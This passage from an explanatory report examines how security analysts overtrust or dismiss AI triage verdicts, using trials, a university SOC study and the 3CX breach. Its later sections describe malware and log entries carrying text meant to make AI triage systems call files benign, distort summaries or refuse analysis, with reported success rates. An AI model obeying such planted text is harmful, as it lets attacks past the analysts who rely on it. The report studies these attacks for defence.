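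A likelier reason is that a malicious verdict gives the analyst something to check. In one explanation that Bono prints, the agent calls an email malicious because of a fake DocuSign notice with a link to a suspicious domain, and an analyst can look at the link. His example of an explanation for a benign verdict mostly lists things the agent did not find, and confirming that nothing is wrong means repeating the whole investigation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research consistent with this, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone.

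A confident tone may also increase overtrust. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 58 people without professional security experience judged emails or network traffic with a chatbot's help. They accepted its suggestions more readily when it sounded confident, whether or not it was right. Bono's planted explanations sounded as confident as the real ones.

The planted false alarms also left less room to measure deference, because those emails evidently looked suspicious already. The control group called them malicious 48% of the time, compared with 35% for the other harmless emails.

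The order of the queue may also explain part of the effect. The AI group saw nearly all its malicious emails in the first five, then worked through 20 that were almost all harmless, which could make anyone less watchful. The control group saw its emails in shuffled order. The blind group had the AI group's order without the verdicts, so its miss rate would separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's table of agreement rates omits that group.

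### Should analysts see the benign verdicts at all?

Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't review the agent's benign verdicts. He argues that analysts mostly agree with these verdicts, so reviewing them takes a lot of time and adds little protection. Microsoft's product already works this way.

The same results can also be read as a reason to keep the analyst. Unaided analysts caught 83% of the planted misses, and showing analysts the AI's verdict lowered that rate to 54%. Changing the display could fix this. Automatic closure would have caught none of the misses.

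For the 20 emails in each queue that the AI called benign, the options compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Chance of catching the one malicious email | Harmless emails wrongly flagged, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| AI closes them automatically | 0% | 0 |
| Analysts review them and see the verdict | 54% | about 2.7 |
| Analysts review them without the verdict | 83% | about 6.7 |

The control group's analysts were quick to call emails malicious, and they wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones. Their ability to tell malicious emails from harmless ones, measured as d′ in signal detection theory, was about 1.3 on this part of the queue, compared with about 1.2 for the AI group. These are rough figures from group averages, but they suggest that seeing a benign verdict mainly raised the amount of evidence analysts wanted before they called an email malicious, and had much less effect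 on their ability to read the evidence.

Whether the higher threshold is a mistake depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With one bad email in 20, and ignoring the analysts' time, the control group's pattern is better only if a missed attack does at least 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. Bono's scoring weighted a miss four times as heavily. The ratio seems likely to be higher than 14 for a phishing email that leads to a stolen password and then to a break-in.

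The time needed for review is the better argument for automatic closure. Bono's timing table is labeled in seconds, but the figures must be minutes, since nobody opens a folder and judges an email in two seconds. The AI group spent 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 for the control group. It spent 1.8 minutes on each harmless email, so reviewing the 20 emails judged benign would take roughly 36 minutes, or a little over an hour for each planted miss caught. Many SOCs would accept that, but in the example SOC, where one closure in nearly 10,000 is wrong, the same pace and catch rate would mean more than 500 hours of review for each attack found.

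The case for closing benign alerts unread therefore depends on how rare the misses are. Analysts' deference adds little to that case, because a SOC can hide the verdict until the analyst has decided. Green mentions this method, which reduces over-reliance according to *Trusting the Tool*. Bono didn't test it, but his control group shows roughly what analysts can do without a verdict.

### How far the result carries

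Each analyst faced only one planted error of each kind. The 46% and 17% are about 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52. Treating each analyst's answer as independent gives a rough 95% interval of 12 to 46 points for the effect of seeing a wrong benign verdict, so the effect is very likely real, but its size is uncertain. Bono found no significant effect for wrong malicious verdicts, but the interval runs from 13 points less agreement to 24 points more. The trial therefore doesn't rule out substantial deference there, and a larger one might detect it.

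The errors were made by switching the verdict on ordinary phishing emails, so no adversary had designed them. An email that fools the AI could be easier for a person to catch, for instance if it contains a strange paragraph addressed to the software. It could also be harder to catch if the text that misled the AI is just as convincing to the analyst, or if an attacker has influenced the AI's explanation.

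The setting was also easier than a real SOC in some ways. One email in five was malicious, so analysts had frequent reminders that attacks exist. They used the agent for a single session of under an hour, so they didn't have months of correct verdicts to make them complacent. But they also had no colleagues to ask and no company of their own to protect. It's hard to say whether the figure in a real SOC would be higher or lower than 46%.

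Microsoft ran the trial on its own product, and the conclusion supports how the product already works. To his credit, Bono planted errors that his agent hadn't made and published the miss rate that counts most against his recommendation.

### A bigger headline with no wrong verdicts

*Beyond the Hype* (2025), by the nonprofit industry body Cloud Security Alliance, is the other well-known experiment with SOC analysts, and it seems at first to show the opposite. Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* says the company commissioned the study, which tested its own product. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says Dropzone AI had no influence on the content.

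In July and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two simulated alerts, either with Dropzone's AI agent or manually with standard cloud security tools. One alert concerned access to a cloud storage bucket and the other a series of failed logins. The researchers then marked each participant's judgment of whether the case needed further action as correct or incorrect.

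| | Correct with AI | Correct without AI | Average time with AI | Average time without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage alert | 97% | 68% | 58 minutes | 105 minutes |
| Failed logins | 85% | 63% | 30 minutes | 78 minutes |

The accuracy figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025). Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives 86% and 81% for the manual group, which would make the advantage much smaller. The Alliance's headline of "22–29%" higher accuracy matches only the lower pair of manual figures, when read as a difference in percentage points.

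The study can measure overtrust only if some participants met a wrong AI verdict, and neither the Alliance's summaries nor Dropzone's mention one. Both alerts had already passed initial triage, according to Dropzone AI, and the report describes its subject as investigations in which people "validate a malicious finding". If the AI was right both times, an analyst who copied its answers and one who checked everything would both have scored perfectly. The published figures don't show whether the 15% who got the failed-login case wrong with the AI's help rejected a correct verdict, misread it, or followed a mistake by the AI.

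Both groups of participants rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, which Virtualization Review takes as a sign that they weren't relying on the AI too much. But people who accept a wrong verdict can feel as sure as people who have checked a right one. The Alliance's study is decent evidence that a good AI agent helps analysts when it is right, and is consistent with the Microsoft trial, in which the AI group also did better on most emails.

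Studies of AI in daily use have a similar gap. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a university's SOC and built an AI assistant with its analysts, most of them students. In the last four months, the analysts who tried the assistant reused its output in more than 90% of their closing reports. Banstola and colleagues attribute this largely to how easy the output was to verify, because the assistant laid out its evidence the way analysts did by hand and later added screenshots of each lookup. The analysts also grew more comfortable trusting the assistant as they adapted its instructions to their own habits. Their trust could be well earned or the start of complacency, and finding out which would require rechecking a sample of the closed tickets to see how many were wrong.

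## Underuse: when analysts dismiss a correct warning

Underuse means ignoring or discounting a correct AI verdict or alert. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes a famous case from 2013, when attackers broke into the network of the American retailer Target and installed malware to steal customers' card data. A $1.6 million detection tool that Target had bought months earlier spotted the malware. Target's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to its SOC in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that feature off. Alahmadi and her co-authors say this is common because most SOCs don't trust detection tools enough to let them interrupt the business.

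Dismissing a correct warning is underuse even if most competent analysts would have done the same, so underuse, unlike overtrust, isn't always a lapse of judgment. In the example SOC, ten out of eleven flagged alerts are harmless, so it makes sense to doubt any one of them. Analysts also dismiss correct warnings when the AI is usually right. In the Microsoft trial, they rejected 12% of the correct malicious verdicts.

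### Compliance and reliance

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, distinguishes two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is the tendency to act when the system warns, and reliance is the tendency to hold off while it is silent. An analyst complies by investigating an email the AI has flagged, and relies on the AI by leaving unflagged emails alone.

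The two should depend on different numbers. How readily an analyst acts on a warning should depend on the share of warnings that are real, which is about 9% in the example SOC. How far the analyst relaxes should depend on the share of silences that are right, which is 99.99%. (Both also depend on how much harm each error does.)

The same analyst can therefore overtrust an AI's benign verdicts and underuse its malicious ones. Reminding analysts that the AI makes mistakes could backfire, because they might check a few more of the benign verdicts but also dismiss more of the real warnings.

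*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms damage only compliance and misses damage only reliance. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge, and pressed a key when its reading left the safe range. Reading the gauge took some mental arithmetic. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the reading left the safe range in 40 of them.

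One group of students worked unaided. The other three groups each had a different voice alarm. One alarm was perfect, one missed most failures, and one gave many false alarms. Students with an imperfect alarm knew in advance which kind of error it made.

| Alarm | Failures announced, out of 40 | False alarms | Response time when the alarm was right | Students' d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 seconds (no alarm) | 3.03 |
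| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| Many misses | 8 | 0 | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |
| Many false alarms | 40 | 32 | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |

Misses did not reduce students' compliance with the alarm. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students responded as fast as those with the perfect alarm. False alarms made students about four times slower to respond to a real failure. They also made students worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no alarm.

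False alarms also reduced reliance. The false-alarm-prone system never missed a failure, so its users could safely ignore the gauge until the alarm sounded. But they followed the joystick target much less accurately during the silent periods than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests they kept checking the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues think one reason may be that a false alarm is obvious at once while a miss can go unnoticed, so people who meet many false alarms may decide the whole system is unreliable. The constant interruptions may also have distracted this group, which heard 72 alarms compared with eight in the miss-prone group.

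The groups had only seven or eight students each, and false alarms mostly slowed students' compliance. Students with the system prone to false alarms still agreed with 93% of its correct alarms, because a second look at the gauge was enough to confirm them. An analyst who needs fifteen minutes to confirm an alert can't double-check every one, so they are more likely to dismiss an alert they doubt.

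The students also saw after every trial whether they had been right. Analysts find out about false alarms every day but may never hear about a miss. I therefore expect false alarms in a SOC to weaken compliance more than reliance, though this experiment can't confirm it.

If so, a more sensitive AI can make a SOC less safe. In the example SOC, raising the AI's detection rate from 95% to 99% cuts the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks from 9% to about 2%. Suppose analysts had time to review every flagged alert, but the extra false alarms made them 5% less likely to act on a real warning. The SOC would then stop slightly fewer attacks than before.

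### Why people miss rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even when no alarm is involved. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search for tools in artificial images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

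People who rarely find anything become more willing to answer "nothing there". They answer faster and look at fewer objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening. They also raise fewer false alarms, so in signal detection terms, much of the effect is a higher threshold for reporting a threat.

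Some of the effect comes from haste. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let participants correct their last answer in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, the participants caught many of their own misses. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) calls the effect stubborn and cites studies that found it in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking for road hazards. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, reports no such effect, even in novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

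*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe's group later tried, including pairing up searchers and forcing people to slow down. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people whether they had been right. It also raised false alarms, so it may have lowered people's threshold for reporting a target without improving their ability to recognize one. Adding known targets to the stream has had mixed results too. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, readers found no more cancers with this method than when two people read each image.

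The problem may be worse for kinds of targets that rarely appear. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches from a mobile game in which players screen luggage. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognize, so rarity probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, SOCs are in a similar position, because they see few real attacks and those attacks are of many different kinds, so each kind is even rarer.

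All of these experiments used images, and reading an alert and its logs is a different task. If the effect carries over, an AI triage assistant should reduce it for the alerts it flags. In the example SOC, 9% of flagged alerts are real, compared with 0.2% of raw alerts, and 9% is close to the prevalence at which Wolfe's volunteers missed 16% of targets. The effect should be stronger for the alerts the assistant closes, because an analyst who reviews a sample of them is looking for one attack in nearly 10,000 alerts, far rarer than any target in the 2005 experiment.

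### What analysts call a false alarm

Alahmadi and her co-authors surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. One lead analyst told them that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that the team still had to look at every one. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often raise false alarms and two disagreed. Five agreed that their tools often miss attacks, six disagreed and nine were neutral. This fits the idea that analysts learn far more about false alarms than about misses.

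When the interviewers asked what "false positive" meant, they learned that the 99% were mostly benign triggers, which are correct matches on legitimate activity. One customer sold a piece of furniture with "drop table" in its name. Attackers use the same words as a database command to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The SOC couldn't turn the rule off because a real attack would trigger it in the same way.

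Analysts also used the label "false positive" for risks the organization had decided to accept. Some customers ran many outdated versions of Java, a software platform, and the tools correctly flagged each one as vulnerable. A SOC that labels these alerts false positives makes the tool look less accurate to its analysts than it is, and loses track of which warnings were actually wrong.

Analysts who work for outside customers have a reason to forward too many warnings. An engineer at one such SOC said that most analysts are afraid not to raise an alarm with the customer. The customer then has to sort the real warnings from those sent just in case, and may dismiss a real one, as Target did.

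The interviews describe attitudes and don't measure how many real attacks analysts dismissed. The researchers recruited participants through senior managers, and only two of the survey respondents used machine learning tools. But analysts can explain away an alarm as normal for their organization whatever kind of tool raised it. That explanation is usually correct, but in March 2023 the habit helped attackers.

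### The 3CX warnings

3CX makes telephone software for businesses. Attackers, whom several security firms linked to North Korea, first got in when an employee installed a tampered copy of trading software, according to MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*. They then reached the systems 3CX uses to build its desktop app. The company then signed their malware with its own digital signature and sent it to customers as an update.

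The timeline below draws on statements by 3CX and by the security companies SentinelOne (2023), CrowdStrike (2023) and Huntress (2023). The forum posts come from Goodin's (2023) Ars Technica article, *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 13 | 3CX signs a tampered version of its Windows app | Huntress |
| March 22 | SentinelOne's software starts to flag and quarantine the app; a customer asks about it on 3CX's forum | SentinelOne, Goodin |
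| March 22–28 | More customers report the warning, decide that it is false and create exceptions so that the app can run | Goodin |
| March 28 | A 3CX support employee tells customers to ask SentinelOne | Goodin |
| March 29 | CrowdStrike reports malicious activity from the app, including intruders typing commands by hand in a few cases | CrowdStrike |
| March 30 | 3CX acknowledges the problem and apologizes | 3CX |
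| March 31 | CrowdStrike finishes taking the installer apart and confirms that it is malicious | CrowdStrike |

SentinelOne's product was a detector on each computer, not an AI triage assistant, but people overruled it as an analyst might overrule an assistant. It correctly blocked the app by default, and customers who created exceptions removed that protection. An exception also does more damage than dismissing one warning, because it suppresses later warnings that might have changed someone's mind.

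3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, said in CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack* that security tools often flag internet phone apps, so "we didn't take it that seriously". The company did upload the app to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus engines, and none of them flagged it. It checked again a few days later and got the same result, according to an email from Galea quoted in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023).

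A clean VirusTotal scan was poor evidence about this warning. SentinelOne had flagged what the app did when it ran, such as injecting code into another program's memory. VirusTotal mostly examines the file itself, and scanners often miss new malware. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning like this has a 1% chance of being real, and that VirusTotal gives a clean result for 90% of new malware of this kind and 95% of harmless apps. By Bayes' theorem, the clean result lowers the chance only from 1% to 0.95%. A second clean scan of the same file adds even less, because it mostly repeats the first.

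Other reassuring signs were just as weak. The digital signature proved that the app came from 3CX, but the attackers controlled the systems that built it. Apple had checked the Mac version for malware and found none, CyberScoop reported. The malware waited seven days before contacting its operators, according to Huntress, so a customer who allowed the app and then watched for suspicious traffic would have seen none at first.

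The number of complaints was ambiguous, because a glitch in the security product and a tampered app update could each set off the same warning for many customers at once. Customers saw that many others had the same warning and concluded that the product had a glitch. Someone had to examine what the app was doing to tell the two causes apart.

Nobody on the forum thread took on that job. One customer asked 3CX to settle the question directly with SentinelOne. The support employee replied that "it's not exactly our place to comment on it" and sent customers back to SentinelOne. Another customer had followed the advice to create an exception but was uneasy about "defaulting to trust". The customers had the authority to keep the app blocked, but most lacked the means to investigate it. 3CX was far better equipped to investigate because it had the source code, but it treated the warning as someone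 else's responsibility.

Dismissing the warning was more understandable at the time than it may seem in hindsight. Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Technology Institute, pointed out that in the same week Microsoft's Defender software falsely marked many links to the video service Zoom as malicious. Acting on a warning can also be disruptive. Even after the attack became public, Huntress chose not to cut affected computers off from the network automatically, because this might have taken down customers' phones.

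But the possible harm should have counted for more. 3CX had more than 600,000 customers, so even a 1% chance that its update was malicious justified a few days of expert work. In the meantime, customers could have left the app blocked and used 3CX's browser version. The company later recommended that version and said it did 95% of what the app did.

The damage was smaller than the number of 3CX customers suggests. 3CX said the vast majority of systems with the malicious files were never infected, and MITRE says that only a subset was affected and that the attackers later targeted the defense and cryptocurrency sectors. 3CX had an obvious interest in playing down the damage, but CrowdStrike also reported hands-on activity in only a few cases, which fits a highly selective attack.

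### 108 tickets at a university

At 3CX the warnings proved correct, so the dismissals were clearly underuse. Underuse is much harder to recognize while it is happening. The best recent example comes from the university SOC where Banstola and colleagues spent 14 months and deployed their AI companion. Between April 29 and July 31, 2026, six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets (the SOC's records of individual alerts), and three of them handled 100 of the tickets.

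Analysts reused at least some of the AI's text in 98 tickets (91%). They were less willing to accept its judgment, keeping its verdict in 72 tickets (67%) and its recommendation in 74 (69%). The published counts can be combined to show what happened to each kind of verdict:

| AI's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | As uncertain | As malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
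| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Analysts lowered 34 of the AI's verdicts and raised two. They accepted every benign verdict (full reliance) but only 22 of the 30 malicious ones (partial compliance). All seven outright conflicts were alerts that the AI labeled malicious and the analyst closed as benign.

There is a good case that the analysts were right to overrule the AI. Of the 26 verdicts they lowered from uncertain to benign, 15 came from one rule that detects Cloudflare tunnels, which make a computer reachable from outside without exposing it directly to the internet. The AI was uncertain because such traffic looks odd, but the analysts knew that students at the university often set up tunnels on their own devices. Banstola and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasoning was sound except that it lacked the local base rate for these tunnels.

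In one of the seven conflicts, the AI was plainly wrong. The alert linked to a known piece of malware as background reading, and the AI reported the malware as if the SOC had found it on the computer in question. The researchers consider the other six to be judgment calls. In four of them, the firewall had blocked traffic from a large cloud provider that matched a known attack pattern. The AI called the traffic malicious, while the analyst called it benign because nothing had got through. They may not have disagreed about the facts, since the AI was judging whether someone had attempted an attack and the analyst was judging whether anyone needed to respond.

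The same tickets can also be read as underuse. Attackers use Cloudflare tunnels too, and a sample alert reproduced by the researchers names a hacking group that does. An intruder who used one at this university would blend in with the students, and an analyst who had closed a dozen such alerts would probably close that one too. Five of the six judgment calls depended on how much weight to give an internet address with a clean reputation. Anyone can rent a server from a large cloud provider, so a clean address is weak evidence, just as 3CX's clean scan was.

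The study can't show which reading is right, because it has no independent record of which alerts were real attacks. The analysts read the AI's reasoning before they decided, so their verdicts can't serve as ground truth. They also chose which tickets to give the AI. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest having other analysts redo some of the tickets.

That would help, but 34 lowered verdicts are too few to show much. Even if a perfect recheck found no attacks among them, the true rate of wrongly lowered verdicts could be as high as about 8%. If one in a hundred lowered verdicts were a real attack, a rate that would be alarming in a busy SOC, the recheck would have only a 29% chance of finding any.

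Asking analysts to explain each dismissal may not reveal whether they acted from knowledge or habit. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working SOC real alarms from their own queue. The employees judged 83% of them correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. A SOC that overturned every badly explained dismissal would therefore overturn many correct ones.

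The university study has a clearer case of underuse from its first month. Analysts worked only three tickets with the AI before May 28, although the researchers say the text it produced from its lookups was correct. One analyst insisted on repeating each lookup by hand. Analysts became much more willing to use the AI once the researchers added the screenshots, and in the last four weeks of the recorded period they used it on 48% of the SOC's tickets. Other things changed over the same months, including the layout of the reports and the analysts' customized instructions, so the screenshots probably don't explain the whole increase.

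Screenshots let an analyst quickly confirm that the AI didn't invent a result, but they don't help the analyst decide how much the result matters. A screenshot of 3CX's clean VirusTotal scan, for example, would have confirmed that the result was real without showing how much weight to give it.

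## How attackers mislead the AI and, through it, the analyst

A researcher chose which verdicts would be wrong in the Microsoft trial, but attackers can influence which ones are wrong in a working SOC. This makes accuracy figures less informative than they appear. An AI triage assistant that catches 95% of attacks in testing may catch far fewer of the attacks designed to fool it.

### Why average accuracy doesn't carry over

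A miss rate from a test is a weighted average. If the test contains several kinds of attack, where w is each kind's share of the test and m is the AI's miss rate on it, then:

average miss rate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + …

Even in a well-run test, the AI's average miss rate depends on the mix of attacks, which a real attacker is free to change. Suppose 96% of the test attacks are of familiar kinds, of which the AI misses 1%, and the other 4% are of a kind it always misses. The average miss rate is about 5%, the same as in the example SOC, but an attacker who sends only the unfamiliar kind gets past the AI every time.

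Attackers who buy the same product, or rent the same underlying model, can do much of their search for a weak spot in private. They can try variations until one works, and the target never sees the failures. Attackers without that access have to learn from how the target behaves, which is slower and less reliable. For example, a stolen account that still works the next day may mean that nobody acted on the alert.

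Attackers can then reuse what they find against other companies that run the same model, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, whereas tired analysts each make different ones.

Attackers who find a weakness in the AI can also save it for the attack that matters most to them. Most of the example SOC's 20 daily attacks might be automated scans that would have failed anyway. If the AI catches 19 of the 20 attacks but misses an intruder with a stolen administrator password, its detection rate is still 95%.

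Repetition also helps attackers, even those who learn nothing from earlier attempts. If each attempt independently has an 8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%.

The 57% figure assumes that the ten attempts are independent. If an attacker sends ten copies of one file to a model that always gives the same file the same answer, they amount to a single attempt, and the chance stays at 8%. With ten slightly different files, the chance would fall somewhere in between. An attacker who adjusts after each failure could do better than 57%. But each failure against the real target is an alert that the AI has judged malicious, so a SOC that connects these alerts may discover the attacker before an attempt succeeds.

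### What reaches the analyst

To judge whether human review can help, it is more useful to classify these attacks by what the analyst sees than by technique, which is how security researchers usually classify them. The analyst may see a false benign verdict, a distorted summary, a decoy investigation or an aborted analysis.

An attacker's most obvious aim is to make the AI call malware benign. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early attempt, a malware sample that someone in the Netherlands uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal in June 2025. It contained text meant to make an AI report that it had found no malware. The text failed against both OpenAI models the researchers tried, o3 and GPT-4.1. The malware also looked unfinished. For example, it printed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it to anyone. Two failures are weak evidence about other models,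 but there is no sign that this sample ever fooled a real system.

Some later attempts did better. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from the networking company Cisco's threat research group, Talos, traces 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026 that contain text aimed at AI systems. The best techniques moved the outcome in the attacker's favor in about 35% of test runs. At least four separate groups or individuals copied the text from the earliest of these malware families, word for word, into nine other scripts. This copying shows that the idea is popular, but not that it works, because adding a few lines of text takes an attacker almost no effort.

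The AI can give a distorted summary without giving a false verdict. It might mark an alert "uncertain" and pass it to an analyst with a summary that omits the one login that mattered or describes that login as routine. A distorted summary is harder to notice than a false verdict because the analyst has nothing to disagree with. It can also lead to a false verdict in workflows like that of Eilertsen and colleagues, where the model judges the alert from its own summary.

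In a decoy investigation, everything the AI reports may be true. An intruder sets off a conspicuous but unimportant alert, and the AI and the analyst investigate it properly while the real intrusion continues elsewhere. Checking the evidence more carefully won't help here, because the evidence is sound. The analyst has to ask what else is happening at the same time. (Attackers can also use decoys in bulk to fill up the queue.)

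The best-known recent example is of the last kind, an aborted analysis. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyzes a Mac backdoor containing text intended to make an AI triage system give up on the file or refuse to analyze it. The backdoor steals browser data and saved passwords and lets its operator run commands. SentinelLABS, the research arm of SentinelOne, links it with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea.

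Nobody has shown that this worked, and SentinelLABS reports no test of the text against any model. It reports that VirusTotal's antivirus engines still weren't flagging the malware about a month after someone uploaded it. Those missed detections aren't evidence that the text fooled an AI, because ordinary malware also gets past those engines, and Apple's built-in protection had recognized the file since early June.

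Attackers have tried the same thing in at least one real operation. *GuardBreaker* (2026), from the security company ESET, describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script contained text meant to make an AI code scanner refuse to read the rest of the file. ESET reports no evidence that this worked, but the text suggests that the group expected the target's defenses to include an AI.

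The harm from an aborted analysis depends on what the SOC does with unfinished cases. If they go to a person, the attacker gains only time. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that*, a newsletter from August 2026, warns that human follow-up after a refusal may give an attacker enough time to finish. If the software treats "no verdict" as "nothing found" and closes the alert, the SOC misses the attack.

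Analysts can see when the AI aborts an analysis, and they might reasonably treat a file that makes it refuse as more suspicious. But AI systems also refuse for reasons unrelated to an attack. When Cisco Talos tested 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting on security work, higher reasoning settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked responses. If refusals are common in a SOC, analysts will learn to clear them quickly, as they do with other frequent false alarms.

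These malware samples are known because someone caught them. A file that fooled both the AI and the analyst would be much less likely to appear in a security company's report, so the public cases can't show how often such attacks succeed.

### How often text in logs misleads the AI

Experiments give a better idea, at least of how the AI behaves. Four studies from 2026 put misleading text into logs and measured how often a model, or a filter in front of it, let the attack through:

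- Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found that attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time on average and 11.8% under the strongest defense, with summaries easier to corrupt than verdicts.
- Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, report an average success rate of 83.4% across three models and a residual rate of 8.4% after several layers of defense.
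- Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested agents that fix software faults, not SOC assistants, and found success rates from 0% to 86.2% depending on the model, while an instruction not to make changes cut most models to 0% but left the worst at 30%.
- *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) reports that one layer of filtering stopped 3 of 20 attempts, leaving the other 17 for later defenses to deal with.

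The studies used different models and definitions of success, so averaging their results would be meaningless. Pandey and Bhujang's figures come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model released in 2024, reading artificial logs. Current models probably resist misleading text better. The 0% in Shah's study is for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model, but zero successes in 160 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2% for the fixed list of attacks tested. An attacker who can watch the results and try again is harder to resist, and Pandey and Bhujang say they didn't test this.

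The filter in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* caught only 3 of 20 attempts because it looked for known patterns and odd structure, not for meaning. This result bears on Fetterman's claim that text aimed at an AI is always detectable because it has to be in plain language for the model to read it. The text is always there to find, but a filter also has to recognize it as an attack, and logs and emails are full of ordinary sentences.

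An analyst who opens the original log may notice the manipulation, since a sentence addressed to an AI looks out of place in a record of web traffic. But this only helps if analysts open the log, and the AI's summary is meant to save them from doing so.

### When both checks fail together

An attack gets past both the AI and the analyst with this probability:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(analyst misses | AI missed)

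The second factor is the analyst's miss rate on attacks that the AI has already missed, measured after the analyst has seen the AI's assessment. Using the analyst's ordinary miss rate instead is an easy mistake, and it treats the two checks as independent.

The Microsoft trial gives a figure for each case: 17% for analysts working without the AI and 46% for those who saw a wrong benign verdict. With an AI miss rate of 5%, and if analysts could somehow review every alert, the example SOC's 20 daily attacks would turn out as follows:

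| What happens to the AI's benign verdicts | Analyst's miss rate | Both miss | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts review the alerts without seeing the verdict | 17% | 0.85% | one every six days |
| Analysts review the alerts and see the verdict | 46% | 2.3% | one every two days |
| The AI closes the alerts automatically | 100% | 5% | one a day |

A SOC that assumed independence would expect one miss every six days and get almost three times as many.

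These rates are for average attacks. If an attacker's chosen input raised the AI's miss rate from 5% to 35%, roughly the success rate of the best techniques in Fetterman's tests, the AI and the analyst would both miss 6% of attacks if the analyst judged independently and 16% if the analyst depended on the AI. That dependence multiplies the risk by 2.7 at either AI miss rate, but it adds more missed attacks when the AI is easier to fool.

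The 46% reflects only one source of dependence, the influence of the AI's verdict on the analyst. Another is that the AI and the analyst often read the same material. The Microsoft trial can't show how much this matters, because no attacker designed its planted errors. To find out, researchers would need to give analysts attacks that had fooled the AI.

The same formula applies when the second reviewer is another AI. Two copies of one model reading the same text will probably fail together very often. This should happen less often if the second model is different or looks at different evidence, but a SOC would have to measure this.

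### The HAT-Lab experiment

Most studies of automation bias use a machine that makes mistakes by accident, but *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when someone has tampered with the AI. On the researchers' platform, HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), 303 people each worked with an AI agent on three of nine everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or booking travel. In every task, the researchers had corrupted the agent's information, memory or tools so that it misled the person using it.

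Participants got one of three warnings. Some saw a static notice once, at the start. Others saw a small reminder with every answer from the agent. The rest were interrupted by an alert when the agent's output was suspicious and had to acknowledge it before continuing. After each task, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as detection.

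| | Static notice | Persistent reminder | Interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 8.6% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| IT and technical workers | 6.8% | 18.4% | 22.2% |
| Everyone else | 9.6% | 21.5% | 26.5% |

Even the 8.6% figure is an overestimate because it includes people who were unsure. Only 2.7% of those with the static notice could also describe what had gone wrong.

The most discouraging result is that only 25% of the participants interrupted by a warning reported anything unusual. An alert that appears when the output is suspicious requires something to have detected the problem already, and in a SOC, a detector that good could withhold the verdict. Some participants took the warnings as a good sign. Those who missed an attack despite a reminder or an alert often said they trusted AI agents more afterwards.

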